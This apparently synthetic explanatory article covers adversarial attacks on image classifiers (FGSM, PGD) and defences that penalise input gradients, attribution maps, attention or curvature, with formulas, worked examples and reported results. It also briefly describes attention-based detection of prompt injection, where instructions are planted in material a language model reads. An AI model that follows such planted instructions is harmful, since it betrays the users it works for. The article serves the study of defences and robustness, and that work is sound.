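# Training models against adversarial attacks with attention and feature-influence signals

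## What is a training signal built from feature influence?

A training signal built from feature influence is a number, computed from a measurement of which parts of an input drive a model's answer, that the training procedure tries to make small. Researchers first built tools for making these measurements to explain models to people. Some then began using the measurements in training to defend against adversarial attacks, which are deliberate changes to a model's input, often too small for a person to notice, that make the model give a wrong answer. Researchers have studied these attacks most closely on neural networks that classify images. The standard defence, adversarial training, shows the network attacked images while it learns. Training with feature influence is a more indirect defence that aims to make the network depend less on whatever an attacker can exploit.

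### One image and one small change

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave what is still the usual illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a picture that GoogLeNet, a network for classifying photographs, labelled "panda", and shifted its pixel values up or down by .007 on the network's own scale. This corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The new picture looks the same as the old one to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon".

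An input altered in this way, within a stated limit, so that the model gets it wrong is an adversarial example. The limit matters, because anybody can change a classifier's answer by painting over the panda. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore begin by fixing a set of perturbations δ that the attacker may add to an image x. The set they use, and the most common one since, is the L-infinity ball of radius ε (epsilon), which contains every δ with

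‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The attacker may change all the pixels at once, but none by more than ε. The ball is a rough stand-in for the set of images that look the same to a person. Mądry and colleagues call fuller notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for later work.

The threat model specifies what the attacker knows as well as which changes are permitted. A white-box attacker has the network's parameters and can compute any derivative of it. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, or build adversarial examples against a substitute network and hope that they transfer to the target.

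Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack at a stated ε. A stronger attack can find a harmful δ that a weaker one misses, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the classifier's accuracy against the worst perturbations the threat model allows.

### FGSM, PGD and adversarial training

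Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters θ, the numbers inside the network, to lower a loss L(θ, x, y). The loss is high when the network gives the correct label y of image x a low probability. The training program computes the derivative of L with respect to θ and uses it to change θ in a direction that lowers L. An attacker can instead hold θ fixed, compute the derivative with respect to the pixels, and change them in a direction that raises L.

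The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

∇ₓL is the input gradient, which has one derivative for each pixel value, and the sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each entry. Every pixel with a nonzero derivative changes by the full ε, in the direction that raises the loss according to the slope at x. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also gives a targeted version, for an attacker who wants a particular wrong label t. It subtracts the step to reduce the loss for that label: x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t)).

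A single long step relies on the slope staying roughly the same all the way, and often it doesn't. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and measures the slope again after each:

xₛ₊₁ = Π( xₛ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₛ, y)) )

The step size α is usually smaller than ε. If a step takes the image outside the ball, the projection Π moves it back in. For the L-infinity ball, this means clipping each pixel's total change to the range from −ε to ε. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points inside the ball to explore more of it.

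They also wrote attack and defence as one problem, and most later work starts from their formula:

minimise over θ:  E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E stands for the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimum by finding parameters that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so adversarial training approximates it. For each batch of training images, the program runs a few steps of PGD against the current network, replaces the images with their attacked versions and updates θ on those. The attack has to run again for each batch because the network has changed since the last one. An earlier recipe from Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the loss on clean images with the loss on FGSM images, at equal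 weight.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes robust training as a multi-objective problem that balances robustness against accuracy on benign inputs. A training signal built from feature influence adds a third objective, which is worth including only if it makes the model more robust than training on the first two alone.

### Measuring influence

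The simplest measure of influence is the input gradient ∂L/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the loss L changes as pixel i changes. One can also differentiate the score F that the network gives to a class, and the derivatives of all class scores with respect to all inputs form the network's Jacobian. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that few people look at raw input gradients of image classifiers because the gradients are so noisy, and that explanation methods tend to smooth the noise away. They suspect that this smoothing may hide a real fault, since many attacks exploit the noisy gradient.

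As an explanation, the gradient has another weakness. It describes the slope at one point, and a function can be flat at a point even though the input plainly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a tiny example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. This f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the gradient gives x no credit for an output that x alone produced. (A flat spot can also stall an attack while adversarial examples remain nearby, one form of the problem that the field calls gradient masking.)

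Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along the straight line from a neutral baseline b, for instance an all-black image, to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

In the example with b = 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore 1/2, and multiplying by the distance 2 gives an attribution of 1. This equals the full change in the output because Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, meaning that the attributions of all the features add up to F(x) − F(b). In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 evaluations of the network.

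Grad-CAM works inside the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, whose layers produce feature maps: grids of numbers, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. For a chosen class with score F, Grad-CAM averages the derivative of F over all Z positions of map Aᵏ and uses the average as that map's weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂F/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ,   heat map = ReLU( Σₖ αₖAᵏ )

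The ReLU discards regions that count against the class. The resulting map is coarse (14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe), but it shows roughly which part of the picture supports "panda" rather than "gibbon".

LIME needs no derivatives. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide an image into super-pixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. They grey out random selections of patches, record the network's output for each altered copy, and fit a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that stay close to the original. Each patch's fitted coefficient is its attribution. A cap on the number of patches keeps the explanation short enough to read. The method is slow, and explaining one prediction of Google's Inception network took them around ten minutes.

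SHAP borrows a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payout among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, let v(S) be the output to expect from the model when only the features in a set S are known. The attribution of feature i, out of M features, is then its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could become known:

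φᵢ = Σ over S without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

These values also sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output when no feature is known. The number of sets S doubles with each added feature, so exact computation is infeasible for images. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP approximates the values with a regression much like LIME's, but with sample weights derived from the game-theoretic rule.

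Attribution methods can disagree about the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues take the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley rule that SHAP uses gives each variable half. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective". Uniqueness proofs for Integrated Gradients do not settle the choice because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses, they fix the class of methods and the path in advance. So the effect of a training term that penalises "influence" depends on how the chosen method defines it, and a different method could pick out other pixels in the same network.

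### Two meanings of "attention"

Attention weights come from the transformer, the architecture of today's language models and of many image models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of an image. Each of its attention heads computes a query vector qᵢ for the token it is updating and a key vector kⱼ for every token it may read from, and turns their match into a weight:

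aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

where d is the length of the vectors. This normalisation, the softmax, makes the weights for each i add up to one. The head then reads a weighted average of further vectors, the tokens' values.

An attention weight is the share of one head's attention that goes to one token. It is not an attribution, because a token can receive a large weight and still contribute almost nothing to the output if its value vector is close to zero or if later layers cancel the head's output. The weights must also add up to one, so a head distributes its full weight even when no token is useful. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) analyses attention-based attributions separately from gradient-based ones because the softmax limits how attention-based attributions can behave.

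Papers on image classifiers often use "attention" to mean the region an attribution map highlights, which need not involve an attention head. For example, *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes guiding a model's attention toward meaningful regions by adjusting a Grad-CAM heat map. Changing a heat map is a different intervention from changing an attention head's weights, so the two uses of the word call for different evidence.

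Attention becomes a training signal only when it enters the loss, and some defences read attention weights without training on them. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) assumes a defender who can observe a language model's attention features but cannot modify the model. *BASIS* (2026) attaches probes to the attention signals from a single pass over the prompt. Both methods are designed to detect prompt injection, which is the planting of instructions in material the model reads, and neither changes the model's own parameters.

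### From a measurement to a loss term

The step from measuring to training is short on paper. Take the ordinary task loss and add a penalty R, computed from the measurement, with a weight λ (lambda):

total loss = L(θ, x, y) + λ · R(θ, x, y)

The program then differentiates the total with respect to θ, as in any other training. The penalty has almost no effect if λ is very small, but if λ is very large, the network can minimize the total by hardly responding to its input, which makes it useless.

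Ross and Doshi-Velez use the squared length of the input gradient, R = ‖∇ₓL‖². For each batch the program computes the loss, works backwards through the network to obtain the gradient with respect to the pixels, and squares and sums its entries. It then works backwards a second time, through that whole calculation, to find how each parameter affects the result. Writing g for ∇ₓL, the second pass yields

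∇θ‖g‖² = 2 · (∂g/∂θ)ᵀ g

which contains second derivatives, once by pixels and once by parameters. Ross and Doshi-Velez trace the technique to Drucker and Le Cun, who introduced it in 1992 as "double backpropagation".

In a linear model with class score w·x, the gradient of the score with respect to x is w at every input, so penalising the gradient's squared length is the same as L2 regularisation of the weights. In a deep network, the gradient differs from image to image, so the penalty affects how the network behaves near the training images and can leave its behaviour elsewhere nearly unchanged.

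Some measurements fit this scheme better than others. Input gradients and Grad-CAM take little compute and can be differentiated again. Integrated Gradients multiplies the computation by the number of points on the line. LIME treats the network as a black box and has no convenient derivative with respect to θ, so it tends to be used in training in other ways. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) uses LIME explanations to identify spurious or unstable features, then suppresses them through masking, gradient regularisation and adversarial training.

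Combinations are common, and they make the evidence harder to read. The 2026 method of Chen, Chen and colleagues adds three weighted terms to the task loss:

total loss = L_cls + λ₁L_adv + λ₂L_egl + λ₃L_reg

L_adv compares the network's predictions and Grad-CAM maps for a clean image with those for its PGD version. L_egl compares the Grad-CAM map with a mask of the region that should matter. L_reg constrains the network's behaviour on blends of training images. If a model trained with all three terms resists attack, the cause could be the adversarial images, the maps or the blending, and only runs that drop one term at a time can separate their effects.

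"Defence-aware training signal" is a convenient description of all such terms, not an established technical name. In the literature, "defence-aware" usually describes the attacker. *MagDR* (2021), a paper on deepfakes, uses "defence-aware attack" to mean the same as "adaptive attack", which is an attack designed with knowledge of the particular defence. *AttriGuard* (2026) uses "defence-aware" for an attacker who works from a description of the deployed defence. The meaning of "adaptive" also varies. *PIPETTE* (2026) notes that security researchers use it for attackers who refine an attack over repeated attempts, whether or not they know the defence, and uses "defense-adaptive" instead for attackers who know the defence.

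### Five kinds of signal

The proposals differ mainly in which property of the measurement they penalise.

The least selective choice is to penalise all sensitivity, with λ‖g‖² or a similar term. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) penalises the derivatives of the class scores instead of the derivative of the loss, in a second phase after ordinary training. Nobody has to decide which pixels are suspect. But a classifier must respond to something, and this method penalises sensitivity to the panda as well as to the leaves behind it.

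A more selective penalty applies only at features that someone has judged harmful. With a mask mᵢ equal to 1 at those features and 0 elsewhere, it takes the form

λ · Σᵢ mᵢgᵢ²

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) took such judgements from expert annotation. It aimed to train models that hold up when conditions change between training and use, not to stop attackers, so robustness against a deliberate adversary needs separate evidence. That robustness also depends heavily on the mask, because an attacker can perturb the pixels that the annotator approved.

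Other methods leave the size of the attributions alone and ask that they stay stable under attack. If A(x) is the attribution map of x and d some measure of distance between maps, a typical term is

λ · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of d( A(x), A(x + δ) )

These objectives have the same form as adversarial training, but with the change in the explanation in place of the loss. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) builds such objectives on Integrated Gradients, with the aim of making explanations trustworthy. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) presents attributional robustness as an extension of the min-max objective for predictions. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2020) similarly defines an explanation as stable if the attribution vector varies little in a small neighbourhood of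 the input. Even a perfectly stable map can highlight the wrong part of the image, a concern raised in the 2026 paper on explanation-guided training.

The term λ‖g‖² controls only the gradient's length, but training can also shape its direction, meaning the pattern it forms across the image. Adversarially trained networks tend to have gradients in which a person can recognise the object. In *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019) asked whether giving a network such gradients would make it robust, and trained a classifier so that its Jacobian would resemble natural images. "Adversarially" in the title refers to training the classifier against a second network, which learns to tell Jacobians from real images while the classifier learns to fool it. The method requires no adversarial examples.

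The remaining proposals restrict internal features or attention. Here the penalty falls on quantities in the middle of the network. *Adversarial robustness via stochastic regularization of neural activation sensitivity* (2020), for instance, regularises how strongly internal activations react to changes in the input. In a transformer the natural target is the attention weight itself. If U is a set of tokens that the model should not lean on, a penalty such as

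λ · Σ over j in U of aᵢⱼ

discourages a head from reading them while it updates token i. For an image model U might hold background patches, and for a language model it might hold text from a web page that the model should treat as data and never as orders.

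## Why should lower sensitivity make a model harder to attack?

A classifier can react weakly to a change in any single pixel but strongly when an attacker changes all of them together. If the loss changes at a constant rate around the image, a simple formula gives the combined effect, and the argument for penalising the input gradient starts from that formula. The loss of a real network curves, though, so the gradient at the image can be small even when the loss rises steeply a short distance away.

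### The first-order argument

Write g for the input gradient ∇ₓL at the image x. For a small perturbation δ, a Taylor expansion approximates the loss after the attack:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ,   where g·δ = Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

The attacker wants g·δ to be as large as possible but may not change any pixel by more than ε. No term gᵢδᵢ can exceed ε|gᵢ|, so

g·δ ≤ Σᵢ |gᵢ||δᵢ| ≤ ε · Σᵢ |gᵢ| = ε‖g‖₁

By Hölder's inequality, g · δ is at most ε‖g‖₁ for any perturbation δ in the L-infinity ball of radius ε, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and ‖g‖₁, its L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The FGSM step, δ = ε · sign(g), reaches this bound, so to first order the worst perturbation in the ball raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁.

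An L2 attacker is instead limited to ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢδᵢ²) ≤ ε, and does best with δ = εg/‖g‖₂, which changes a pixel more where the slope is steeper. The loss then rises by ε‖g‖₂. In general, the rise in loss from an attack limited in the Lp norm depends on the Lq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The Lq norm is called the dual of the Lp norm. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves the general result. The textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the same duality determines the distance from a point to a linear decision boundary.

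### A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs

Consider a linear classifier for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. It has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs, each between 0 and 1. Call the score of the correct class minus the score of its closest rival the margin, so that the classifier is right while the margin stays above zero. Suppose the derivatives of the margin with respect to the inputs have a mean absolute value of 0.001. With ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, the attacker can lower the margin by

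(8/255) × 3,072 × 0.001 ≈ 0.096

An attacker can cause an image with a margin of 0.05 to be misclassified. If the derivatives were half as large and the margin were still 0.05, the attacker could lower the margin by only 0.048, and the image would barely remain correctly classified. These figures are exact because the classifier is linear.

Dividing the margin by the L1 norm gives the smallest change that fools the classifier. This is 0.05/3.072, or about 4/255, before the halving and just over 8/255 after it. *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) uses the same kind of ratio to estimate how close each image is to a wrong answer.

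Random noise of the same size moves the margin far less. If all the derivatives are equally large and someone adds or subtracts 8/255 at random from each input, most of the effects cancel and the margin typically moves by about 0.0017. An attacker who matches every sign to the gradient moves it more than fifty times as far.

The example works only because the margin stayed put. Somebody who halves every weight of the classifier halves its derivatives and its margins together. The image then has a margin of 0.025 against a possible loss of 0.048 and fails as before, and in fact the classifier gives the same answer as before on every input. A useful penalty has to shrink the gradient by a larger factor than the margin. (A network can also have tiny gradients because its output has saturated, which makes it no safer.)

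The sum also depends on the number of inputs, d. With the usual random initial weights, a typical gradient entry shrinks like 1/√d as d grows, so the sum of d entries grows like √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this for a wide class of networks before training, almost regardless of architecture. To test whether it still holds after training, they enlarged the images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, up to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. The gradient's L1 norm still grew with √d in the trained networks, although strong enough PGD training removed the growth.

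### Adversarial training as a gradient penalty

Goodfellow and colleagues' early recipe for adversarial training averages the loss on a clean image with the loss on its FGSM version. Substituting the first-order result gives

½L(x) + ½L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖₁

So one-step adversarial training is approximately ordinary training plus an L1 penalty on the input gradient g, with weight ε/2. The weight is ε if the program trains only on attacked images. Training against L2 attacks gives the same formula with ‖g‖₂ in place of ‖g‖₁.

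The squared penalty that Ross and Doshi-Velez use corresponds to a slightly different attacker. *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) removes the fixed limit, so the attacker can make a change δ of any size, but subtracts ‖δ‖²/(2τ) from the attacker's gain. For a linear loss, an attack of length t gains t‖g‖ − t²/(2τ). The best length is t = τ‖g‖, which gives a gain of (τ/2)‖g‖², a squared-gradient penalty.

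To first order, adding a gradient penalty λ‖g‖₁ to the FGSM recipe only raises the weight on ‖g‖₁ from ε/2 to ε/2 + λ, and a larger ε would do the same. If a penalty on the whole gradient improves on well-tuned adversarial training, the gain must therefore come from something the formula leaves out, such as curvature, or from how well the optimiser minimises the loss.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested how closely the two kinds of training agree. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with L1 and L2 gradient penalties, with one-step attacks in the matching norms, and with seven-step PGD, each at many strengths. The curves for each penalty and its matching attack nearly coincided, and all the methods, including PGD, reached about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. But the attacks used to measure vulnerability could change each pixel by only 0.5% of its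 range, and a straight line is a much better approximation over that distance than over 8/255, which is about 3.1%.

They also found that gradients were much larger on test images than on training images, and that the gap widened as training went on. A penalty that shrinks gradients only on the training images may still leave them large enough on other images for an attacker to exploit.

Researchers are still developing new methods from the first-order view. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) still penalises a model's response to changes of size ε in the most influential directions, but without the repeated gradient steps usually used to find them.

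### What happens to weak features

In a linear model one can follow the penalty down to the individual weights. Chalasani and colleagues take labels y of +1 or −1 and a loss of the form ψ(−y w·x), where ψ is convex and never decreases. Logistic regression fits this form. The worst L-infinity perturbation is δ = −εy · sign(w), and the loss under attack is exactly

ψ( ε‖w‖₁ − y w·x )

The attack takes ε‖w‖₁ off the margin y w·x. One training step on this loss changes weight wᵢ in proportion to

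yxᵢ − ε · sign(wᵢ)

The average of yxᵢ over the data, aᵢ, measures how strongly feature i predicts the label. If a feature has aᵢ = 0.01 and a small positive weight, and ε is 0.031, the average step pushes the weight towards zero at a rate of at least 0.021 times the average slope of ψ. The weight of a feature with aᵢ = 0.2 can keep growing. Adversarial training thus removes features whose link to the label is weaker than the change an attacker can make. This may lower clean accuracy, since many weak features can be informative together.

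The theorem assumes that the two class averages of each feature lie symmetrically around zero, and that the features in question are independent of the others once the label is known. It also covers only a single training step in a one-layer model. For deep networks, Chalasani and colleagues provide only experimental evidence. They used the Gini index, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for sparser maps, to measure how far attributions concentrate on a few features. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the index of Integrated Gradients maps by 0.081, against 0.022 for an L1 penalty on the network's weights, and reduced accuracy less (0.57% against 1.51%). On two tabular datasets, where the models were linear, the weight penalty did about as well as adversarial training. That fits the theory, since a weight penalty acts directly on the gradient only in a linear model.

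### How the attack norm shapes the gradient map

A defender can also run the duality backwards, choosing the pattern that the gradient should have and then deriving an attacker whose training examples produce it. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, do this with the Fenchel conjugate, an operation from convex analysis that turns a cost on perturbations into a penalty on gradients:

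h*(g) = max over δ of { g·δ − h(δ) }

If h is zero inside the L-infinity ball and infinite outside it, h* is ε‖g‖₁. Other choices give other penalties:

| What the attacker may do | Resulting penalty on the gradient | Expected effect on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Change each pixel by at most ε | ε‖g‖₁ | Few highlighted pixels |
| Change each patch by at most ε in L2 norm | ε times the sum of the patches' L2 norms | Few highlighted patches, more connected |
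| Change each pixel freely up to ε₁, at a quadratic cost beyond | ε₁‖g‖₁ + ε₂‖g‖₂² | Sparse, and more stable |
| Change pixels at a quadratic cost that varies by pixel | A weighted sum of squared entries | Less weight where the defender chooses |

An L1 penalty favours sparse gradients because it pushes small entries toward zero as strongly as large ones, whereas a squared penalty pushes less as an entry approaches zero. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, Gong and colleagues measured an average Gini index of 46.5% after standard training. L-infinity training with ε = 0.01 raised the index to 56.7%, and clean accuracy rose from 89.0% to 90.5%. With ε = 0.10, the index reached 65.5% but accuracy fell to 78.9%.

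Their robustness tests attack the saliency maps and don't show whether the predictions withstand attack. They also tried adding the gradient norms directly to the training loss, but the networks did not develop the structured maps that adversarial training gave them, so two objectives that agree to first order can still produce different networks.

### When the slope changes inside the ball

The gradient at x describes the loss at x. The full change in the loss depends on the gradient everywhere along the attacker's path:

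L(x + δ) − L(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇ₓL(x + tδ)·δ dt

The first-order formula uses the gradient at t = 0 for the whole path. If the gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance, which limits the curvature of the loss, the error is at most K‖δ‖₂²/2. This bound grows with the square of the distance, so doubling ε quadruples it. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) starts from the integral along this path to set up its own error bound.

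A little curvature would be enough to let the attack succeed in the linear example. After the halving, the attacker could lower the margin by 0.0482, which left 0.0018. If the derivatives all have the same size, the perturbation has an L2 length of about 1.74, and a curvature of 0.0012 along it uses up the remaining margin. That curvature steepens the slope by less than 8% between the image and the edge of the ball.

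*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) compares one-step with many-step attacks to show that the loss of an ordinarily trained network curves strongly around its inputs. A ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, was attacked on CIFAR-10 with ε = 4/255. It kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM, which takes one step, but only 0.2% under 20-step PGD. If the loss had been close to linear within ε of each image, one step would have done nearly as much damage as twenty. After 20 more rounds of training on adversarial examples, accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD. The extra training had made the network more robust and its loss much closer to linear around the test images.

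Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues present their finding as contradicting this. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because a linear function with a large gradient is easy to attack, and a function that starts with the same gradient and curves upwards is even easier.

### Finlay and Oberman's bounds

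Finlay and Oberman turn the argument into a condition under which no attack of size ε can succeed. They use a loss ℓ equal to minus the margin, so that the classifier is wrong once ℓ rises above zero, and define the largest error of the linear approximation as

ω(ε) = max over x and ‖v‖ ≤ ε of { ℓ(x + v) − ℓ(x) − v·∇ℓ(x) }

With m for the margin of an image, the classifier's answer is safe against every perturbation up to ε if

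m ≥ ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖* + ω(ε)

where ‖·‖* is the dual norm, L1 for an L-infinity attack. In the linear example ω is zero and the condition reads 0.05 ≥ 0.048. Lowering the gradient helps only if the margin stays large and ω stays small. The condition doesn't require a smooth network, which matters because networks built from ReLUs have kinks where the slope jumps.

A simpler bound avoids ω by using M, the largest gradient norm at any input. The nearest adversarial example is then at least m/M away. This bound is safe but usually weak, because one steep spot anywhere in the input space lowers it for every image. In Finlay and Oberman's experiments with L-infinity attacks, it could not rule out 100% error at any ε.

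Nobody can compute ω or M exactly for a large network. Finlay and Oberman estimate them by sampling batches of images and fitting a statistical distribution to the largest values, so the resulting error bounds are no longer guaranteed. For one of their CIFAR-10 networks, the estimated upper bound on error at ε = 8/255 was 55.3%, but attacks produced an error of 58.7%.

Their measurements still show that the gradient and ω can fall together. These are the values on CIFAR-10 in the L2 norm, where adversarial training used seven-step attacks with ε = 8/255 in the L-infinity norm:

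| Training | Mean gradient norm | Largest gradient norm | ω(0.5) | ω(1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.05 | 122.34 | 1.80 | 3.13 |
| Adversarial | 0.40 | 2.52 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Squared L2 gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 0.35 | 1.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Nothing in the penalty's formula requires ω to fall. Finlay and Oberman attribute part of the effect to the way they compute it. To avoid double backpropagation, which differentiates the gradient calculation itself, they move the image a short distance h along the gradient direction d and use

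‖g‖₂² ≈ ( (ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h )²

This compares the loss at two points, so it also changes when the loss curves between them. But the step, h = 0.01, is much shorter than the distances of 0.5 and 1.0 in the table, so it is hard to say how much of the fall in ω this explains.

### Penalising curvature directly

If curvature is a separate weakness, a defender can give it a penalty of its own. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first work out what it should be worth. They approximate the loss near x by a quadratic function with gradient g, and let ν be its largest curvature in any direction (the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives). If the loss has to rise by c before the classifier errs, the nearest adversarial example in L2 distance is at least

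(‖g‖₂/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖₂²) − 1 )

away. Set ‖g‖₂ = 1 and c = 1. As ν approaches zero the distance approaches 1, the first-order answer. At ν = 4 it is (1/4)(√9 − 1) = 0.5, so with the same gradient and the same gap the attacker needs to go only half as far.

An upper bound has the same form, with |g·u| in place of ‖g‖₂, where u is the direction of greatest curvature. The two bounds are equal when the gradient points along u. On CIFAR-10, the average alignment between the gradient and u was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, while two random directions would score about 0.02. The slope therefore tends to steepen along the gradient, which is the direction an attacker first moves in.

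Their penalty, CURE (curvature regularisation), measures how much the gradient changes over a short step in the sign direction:

R = ‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖²,   z = sign(g)/‖sign(g)‖₂

The step length h has to be finite because the class scores in a ReLU network are piecewise linear. Their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and would not capture the changes in slope between pieces. CURE trains the network to keep its gradient steady, without training it to classify attacked images correctly as adversarial training does.

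Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied CURE for 20 epochs (passes through the training images) to networks that had already had ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured by 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255, they report:

| Network and accuracy | Standard training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, robust | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
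| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, robust | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, CURE reached 28.4% accuracy under attack at ε = 12/255, compared with the 33% an earlier paper reported for adversarial training. The abstract calls CURE "on par with adversarial training", which is generous given gaps of 4 to 7 points. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that higher-order effects or poorly chosen settings could explain the shortfall. Still, CURE raised accuracy under attack from 0% to about 40% without training on any adversarial examples, which is strong evidence that curvature matters.

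The WideResNet still had 41.1% accuracy under a longer PGD attack of 100 steps. It had 44.5% under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs instead of computing them directly. If CURE had only hidden the gradients, SPSA should have lowered accuracy more than PGD did. However, these tests predate AutoAttack, the ensemble of attacks that researchers now use to compare defences, and none of the attacks was designed specifically against CURE. Because these experiments used CURE in place of adversarial training, they also can't show whether combining the two would work better than adversarial training alone.

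Later research brings curvature penalties into adversarial training itself, where they address a known failure of the one-step kind. A network that trains on FGSM examples can suddenly lose its robustness late in training, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) puts it down to the narrow range of directions in which FGSM perturbs the images. *SORA* (2026) describes a remedy from 2024 called ELLE, which draws two random points xₐ and x_b near the image, picks a point x_c on the line between them, and penalises

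| L(x_c) − (1 − α)L(xₐ) − αL(x_b) |²

where α is the fraction of the way from xₐ to x_b at which x_c lies. The term is zero if the loss is linear along that line. According to *SORA*, ELLE reduces catastrophic overfitting even with large perturbations and long training. Here an extra term does help one-step adversarial training, by keeping the loss close to the straight line on which a one-step attack depends.

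These methods vary a good deal in how much computation they need. ELLE needs three forward passes and CURE two backward passes, while a strong attack during training takes around ten backward passes. In Mehrpanah and colleagues' experiments, explicit curvature penalties made training about four times slower than standard training. Replacing ReLU with a smoother function also lowers the curvature, without adding a term to the loss.

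## How can a defence look stronger than it is?

PGD follows the input gradient, which a gradient penalty shrinks. If a network trained with the penalty withstands PGD, the loss may be low everywhere in the ball of allowed perturbations, or adversarial examples may remain that the gradient no longer leads PGD to. The second case is called gradient masking, and a high robust accuracy then reflects only the weakness of the attack.

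### A network that saturates

Take a classifier with two classes and an image whose correct class leads by a margin m of 2. The logistic loss is L = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its input gradient is

∇ₓL = − [ 1/(1 + eᵐ) ] · ∇ₓm

The factor in brackets is 0.119. Multiplying the logits, which are the class scores before the softmax, by ten raises the margin to 20 and reduces the factor to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The gradient of the margin becomes ten times larger, so the loss gradient is now about 2 × 10⁻⁸ times the original ∇ₓm. It has shrunk by a factor of nearly six million, and a squared gradient penalty would shrink even more. But multiplying all the logits by ten keeps them in the same order, so every decision is unchanged and every adversarial example that worked before still works.

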